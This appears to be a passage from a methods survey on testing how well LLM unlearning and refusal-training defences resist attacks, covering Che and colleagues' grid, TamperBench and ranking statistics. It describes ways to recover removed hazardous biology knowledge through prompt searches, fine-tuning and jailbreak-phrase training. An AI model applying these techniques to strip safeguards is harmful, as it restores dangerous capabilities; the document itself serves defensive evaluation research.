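| Attack | texts, number of steps, step sizes tried and the rule for choosing the best checkpoint |
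| Precision | number of bits, format and software, for unlearning and for testing |
| Chance | seeds, number of questions and differences between paired runs |

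## Filling in the grid and ranking the results

The comparison by Che and colleagues is probably the closest so far to a filled-in grid, because they tested every unlearning method against every attack. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn WMDP's biology material and saved eight checkpoints for each method. They added a public TAR model, for a total of 65 models, and ran 11 attacks on each.

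Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Two used gradients to search for a string of tokens, one searched for a string to which the model assigned high probability, and one used another language model to propose and revise a suffix. The fifth was a handwritten introduction announcing an expert-checked answer key. The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two added perturbations, one to its embeddings and one to a single layer's activations. One pruned 15% of its weights. The remaining three fine-tuned it, one on unrelated encyclopedia text and two on biology papers, either through LoRA or on all the weights. The same prompt or perturbation had to work for all questions, so it could not supply individual answers.

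### One table, several winners

To rank the methods, Che and colleagues combined forgetting and utility in an unlearning score. With $M$ for the original model and $M'$ for the unlearned one, it is

$$S(M') = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - 0.25}.$$

$W$ is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and 0.25 is the guessing rate. $U$ is utility, a weighted average of MMLU (a quarter), AGIEval, which is another multiple-choice exam (a quarter), and MT-Bench, which grades long written answers (half). The original model scores 0, and a model whose WMDP accuracy has fallen to the guessing rate with no loss of utility scores 1.

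RMU lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44, and utility from 0.65 to 0.59, a drop of 0.06. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45 = 0.84.

For each method, the table shows the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. RepNoise trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text look like random noise. PB&J removes the directions in the activations that matter most for the forget set and least for other text.

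| Model | WMDP, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
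| Representation rerouting (RR) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

A different method ranks first in each of the four columns. ELM has the lowest accuracy without an attack, gradient difference has the lowest after prompt attacks, TAR has the lowest after tampering, and RR has the best unlearning score. Replacing $W(M')$ in the formula with the accuracy after tampering would put a fifth method, RMU, first with 0.16, while RR would drop to 0.07 and TAR would get −0.09.

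TAR's low unlearning score depends heavily on the weight given to writing. If utility were the plain average of the two multiple-choice exams, TAR would score 0.71 instead of 0.09. Che and colleagues gave MT-Bench half the weight because it is the only test of fluency. That seems right, since a model that can't write is of little use, but the weighting is still a judgement about what the model is for.

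Che and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best unlearning score before any attack, so they may have passed over checkpoints that scored slightly lower but resisted tampering much better.

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of attack and needed some of the least compute. A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The gradient-guided prompt searches took thousands of passes through the model and recovered far less. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 texts. Some of the highest accuracies in the table may come from those longer runs.

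### Choosing a baseline for recovery

Prompt attacks also raised the original model's accuracy, from 0.70 to 0.75, although that model had not unlearned anything. Part of RMU's rise from 0.26 to 0.34 under the same attacks may therefore come from better prompting in general. Tampering raised the original model's accuracy only to 0.71.

Comparing how much an attack raises each method's score can also mislead when the methods start from different scores. Tampering raised PB&J's score by 0.33 and RR's by 0.40, which makes PB&J look clearly more robust, but PB&J had forgotten less before the attack, and the two ended up at 0.64 and 0.66. Xiao and colleagues make the same objection. In one comparison, they saved every checkpoint, attacked all of them, and then compared only checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy before the attack.

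In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian and colleagues count only the questions that the model had successfully unlearned, and report the share that an attack brings back. This corrects for what the model could still answer before the attack, but doesn't show how much the method made it forget. Two methods both score 50% if one suppressed 10 answers and the attack brought back 5, while the other suppressed 90 and the attack brought back 45.

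Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is simpler to use in a grid, because it leaves out the starting point and compares the unlearned model with the original after an attack. With the guessing rate of 0.25 subtracted from both accuracies, RR's recovery rate under tampering is (0.66 − 0.25) / (0.71 − 0.25), or 89%. A model that never learned the material might still score slightly above zero, since general biology knowledge is enough to answer some of the questions.

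### Revising the taxonomy from the results

The three axes of scenario, data nature and threat model sort attacks by what an attacker has and wants. Results can show which attacks behave alike. Che and colleagues tabulated the rise in WMDP accuracy, with a row for each model and a column for each attack. They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation. Three patterns explained 89% of it, so a model's results on a few attacks can largely predict its results on the rest.

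The attacks were also grouped by how closely their results agreed. The prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so running all five adds little to running two. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave results unlike those of the other attacks, and even its variants often disagreed with one another. Each variant therefore needs its own entry that lists the texts and the number of steps.

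Pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text fell into the same group as the prompt attacks that use no gradients, although both require access to the weights. They should stay in their current scenario, because scenarios are based on who can carry out an attack. The grouping is still useful to a tester with a small budget. Che and colleagues tested how well every set of three attacks predicted the worst prompt attack on each model, and each of the five best sets included at least one tampering attack.

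The evidence for these groups is limited because 64 of the 65 models are checkpoints from eight training runs, which makes the real sample closer to eight. The analysis also weighted each model by its unlearning score, so the best TAR checkpoint counted about a tenth as much as the best RR one, even though TAR had the most unusual response to fine-tuning of any method. A new defence that worked on a different principle could break up the groups.

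As a check on Che and colleagues' results, the UK AI Security Institute attacked the models with its own prompt method, which the co-authors outside the institute could not see. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did worse than the institute's method on five of the 65 models, whereas it had done worse than the public prompt attacks on only one. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful but imperfect upper estimate of what prompts can recover.

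After Che and colleagues controlled for each model's WMDP score, most of the tampering results predicted little about performance on the institute's other test of hazardous biology. Each cell in the grid should therefore specify the test questions as well as the attack.

All of these results are multiple-choice scores from one base model. The scoring matters most for TAR, whose score of 0.36 after tampering may reflect a broken model as well as resistance. Fan and colleagues also found reversals between relearning and unrelated fine-tuning that depended on the method, which is another reason not to apply this ranking to other models.

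### A similar test on refusals

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) runs a comparable test on models trained to refuse harmful requests rather than unlearned models. Its design still deals with two weaknesses of most unlearning comparisons: badly tuned attacks and attacks that wreck the model.

They tested nine attacks on 21 open models. For eight of the attacks, they ran 40 trials on each model, varying the learning rate, number of steps and other settings, for about 6,700 runs in all. The ninth, which optimises embeddings, took too much compute to tune. From each set of trials, they kept the one with the most harmful replies, provided that the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, the search can pick models that comply with every request but retain very little knowledge. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B with no limit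 cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

A judge model rated the replies from 0 to 1 by whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The most effective attack on each of the 21 models produced a score above 0.74. For 14 of them, that attack was a form of fine-tuning that also teaches the model to respond to a jailbreak phrase, here a claim that the request is educational.

A public version of TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. It gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies. When a language model graded the replies by their meaning, the score rose only to 0.24, so most of the loss was real. This fits what Che and colleagues found, although the two teams share an author, Stephen Casper.

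The 10% limit is relative to each model's own score before the attack, so an attacked TAR model only has to keep 90% of an already low score. A limit relative to the undefended model's score would be fairer, because it would count damage from both the defence and the attack.

Hossain and colleagues also show how much the attacker's budget can change a result, and how a grid with only a weak attack can make a defence look much better than it is. They tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every configuration they tried still scored at least 0.82.

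### Attacks in combination

A real attacker can use several methods together. In PrivUB, as Qian and colleagues found, every prompt attack recovered more after relearning.

Relearning recovers a lot by itself, so a prompt attack would look stronger after relearning even if the prompt contributed nothing. To show that the combination helps, a tester has to compare it with the stronger of the two attacks used alone. If relearning alone brings accuracy to 60%, and relearning with a suffix brings it to 61%, the suffix adds one percentage point.

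The number of combinations also grows quickly. Eleven attacks form 55 pairs, even ignoring order. The correlations found by Che and colleagues can help decide which pairs to test first. Two prompt attacks that succeed on the same models probably exploit the same weakness, so pairing them is less promising than pairing a prompt attack with fine-tuning.

A combined attack's scenario in the grid depends on the answers to the four sorting questions for the attack as a whole. For example, relearning followed by translation goes under the scenario where the attacker holds the weights, and its budget is the sum of the budgets for the two steps.

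### A small grid

The grid below uses Che and colleagues' results for three defences. Each percentage is a recovery rate corrected for guessing. All four cells concern hazardous knowledge in the forget set that the model learned in general training.

| Defence | Querying a hosted model: best of five prompt attacks | Holding the weights: best of six tampering attacks | Holding the weights: 4-bit quantisation | Comparing two versions: detecting a deleted text |
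|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 6% | 89% | not tested | not tested |
| RMU | 18% | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| TAR | 8% | 24% | not tested | not tested |

A company that keeps its weights private would choose RR from this grid. A developer about to publish weights has no good option, since attacks can recover most of the removed knowledge from models trained with RR or RMU, and TAR leaves a model hardly able to write.

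Fan and colleagues quantised an RMU model that had unlearned WMDP, but they trained it with their own settings. Numbers like theirs, taken from other papers to fill gaps, belong in a separate grid or at least need a label giving their source.

The worst result in a row with empty cells is also only a lower bound, because filling in a cell can raise it but not lower it. If quantisation turned out to recover 95% from RR, for example, RR's worst result would rise from 89% to 95%. The average could move either way, though it would exclude the last column, which is a detection score.

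PrivUB includes 11 datasets, 10 models and 10 unlearning methods. That makes 1,100 possible combinations, even before counting different attacks, and Qian and colleagues ran only some of them. Most cells in any realistic grid will stay empty, so a benchmark should first fill the cells relevant to a developer's release plans.

### Worst case or average

The worst case is the right summary when an attacker can try everything and keep what works, as anyone who downloads a model can. The average is more useful when nobody is choosing the attack. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a model to sort complaints isn't looking for the dataset that best restores the removed knowledge, so the average over ordinary datasets is a better estimate of how much will return.

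The two summaries can lead to different conclusions about a defence. In TamperBench, a defence called CRL hardly changed the worst score (0.87, against 0.88 without it) or the average over malicious attacks (0.85 for both), but it lowered the average over harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. CRL may therefore be useful against accidents, even though it does little against an attacker.

Adding an attack can raise the worst case but never lower it. If each attack independently has a 20% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five attacks and 91% with eleven. A team that tests the same defence more thoroughly is therefore likely to report a worse result. Real attacks overlap, so the increase is usually smaller. Part of the increase is also luck, as with the best of many tuning trials.

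Worst cases are comparable only when every defence faced the same attacks with the same number of trials. Even within Che and colleagues' table, the worst case for tampering comes from more attempts than the worst case for prompts, because the fine-tuning attacks came in nine configurations. A tester can remove much of the luck from a worst-case score by rerunning the strongest attack with a new random seed and scoring it on questions not used to choose it.

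Averages have a different weakness because they depend on how many similar attacks are on the list. For example, RR's figures are 6% under prompts and 89% under tampering. Its average is 48% with one attack of each kind, but 20% with five such prompt attacks and one tampering attack, even though RR hasn't changed. Averaging within each group of similar attacks first, then across the groups, avoids this.

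Leaving out failed attacks also makes the average attack look more successful, though it doesn't affect the worst case. Che and colleagues dropped translation and prompts with many worked examples because these consistently failed. Omitting translation could mislead a reader who knows that it worked well against LLMU in Doshi and Stickland's tests.

### When one overall ranking is defensible

A single ranking across cells needs a rule for combining them, and a reasonable-looking rule can contradict itself. Suppose that the accuracy after prompt attacks, the accuracy after tampering and the MT-Bench score each get one vote. In Che and colleagues' table:

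- RR beats TAR by two votes to one, on prompts and writing.
- TAR beats PB&J by two votes to one, on prompts and tampering.
- PB&J beats RR by two votes to one, on tampering and writing.

Because of this cycle, no method is best. Such cycles seem to be common. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found them in 51 of the 57 subjects in a public benchmark that measures language models on accuracy and efficiency.

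Adding up ranks avoids cycles, but it allows an extra method, even a clearly inferior one, to change how the others rank. RR, TAR and PB&J each come first, second and third once, so they tie with a total of 6. ELM does worse than PB&J on all three measures and no better than RR on any. Including it changes the totals to 6 for PB&J, 6.5 for RR and 7 for TAR, so PB&J wins. Gordienko and colleagues found that one extra model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

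A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 underlies both problems. With at least three options and two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking must place A above B. Second, no single voter may always determine the overall ranking. Third, the order of A and B in the overall ranking may depend only on how the voters rank A against B.

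The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, so a rule can still work on sets with a suitable pattern. Gordienko and colleagues study three such patterns. The easiest to picture is single-peakedness, which means the methods can be lined up so that each measure ranks one method highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Unlearning methods might line up from gentle to drastic, with the gentlest ranked highest on utility and the most drastic ranked highest on resistance to tampering. When the rankings are single-peaked, majority voting produces no cycles. With three methods, the test is whether at least one never comes last. RR, TAR and PB&J each come last once, so they fail it. In the benchmark that Gordienko and colleagues examined, the pattern held in every subject for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures.

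Some of the votes in the cycle depend on tiny differences. RR beats TAR on prompts by 0.01 (0.28 to 0.29), and PB&J beats RR by 0.02 on both tampering and writing. If differences of up to 0.02 count as ties, RR and TAR both beat PB&J and tie with each other, and the cycle disappears. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) applies a similar margin, two percentage points of accuracy, in one of its examples. With that margin, models that had looked clearly separated had overlapping ranges of possible ranks.

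An overall ranking is easiest to defend when one method is at least as good as another in every cell that matters, because no choice of weights can then reverse their order. RR is at least as good as ELM on all three measures above. When neither method has such an advantage, a developer can fix the weights in advance from its own threat model, for instance giving tampering no weight if the model's parameters will stay private. The resulting ranking is valid for that developer, but a ranking for everybody is much harder to defend because the order can depend heavily on the weights. In OpenUnlearning's ranking, for example, dropping one score moved gradient difference from last place to first.

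### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

Even within one cell, a ranking from first to eighth suggests more precision than the data support. *evalci* (2026) compares nine language models on 14,042 MMLU questions. Three pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to tell apart, including two models a full percentage point apart. WMDP's biology part has fewer than 1,300 questions, so the one-point gap between RR and TAR under prompt attacks doesn't show which is better.

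All methods answer the same questions, so a tester should compare them question by question. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences between two models' scores on each of $n$ questions, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose one model scores 28% and another 34% on the same 1,200 questions, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 if the models had answered separate sets. Using the same questions helps less when both models mostly guess, because their lucky answers rarely coincide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing these paired differences and their standard errors along with the scores, and working out beforehand how small a difference the test can detect.

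Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and a model that has kept one fact about an author may well have kept others. Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated such clusters of questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* and found that the correct standard error was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignores the clusters.

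Comparing many methods also produces false alarms, because each pair tested is another chance for one, and eight unlearning methods make 28 pairs. In another of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, four equally good models (six pairs) showed at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time, not the intended 5%. On real data from six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before a correction for the number of comparisons, and three did after it.

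Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, turn such tests into a range of ranks for each method. With first place as the best:

1. Test the method against each of the others on the same questions, and correct for the number of tests.
2. Count the methods that are significantly better. The best possible rank is one more than that number.
3. Count the methods that are significantly worse. The worst possible rank is the total number of methods minus that number.

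A rough version of this calculation for Che and colleagues' tampering column treats it as 1,200 independent questions and ignores the pairing. TAR ranks first, RMU second and ELM last. Each of the five methods between 0.64 and 0.67 could rank anywhere from third to seventh, and two of them could rank as low as eighth. Printing these ranges in the table would keep readers from preferring PB&J to RR because of a two-point difference.

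Neuhof and Benjamini found that resampling the questions to estimate the range of each method's rank fails when methods are equally good. Many testers would use this approach, ranking the methods on each resample and reporting the spread of ranks. In simulations with ties, the resulting ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, against 98% for ranges built from pairwise tests.

Like Fan and colleagues' intervals, all of these ranges cover only the choice of questions, not chance differences between runs.

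Neuhof and Benjamini also combine the ranges from several tasks to predict a model's rank on a new task. This requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the old ones. That may be reasonable for another school subject in an exam benchmark, but not for the next attack on a published model. Attackers choose methods because they work against the defences in use, so a defence that ranked first against eleven known attacks could easily rank last against a new one.
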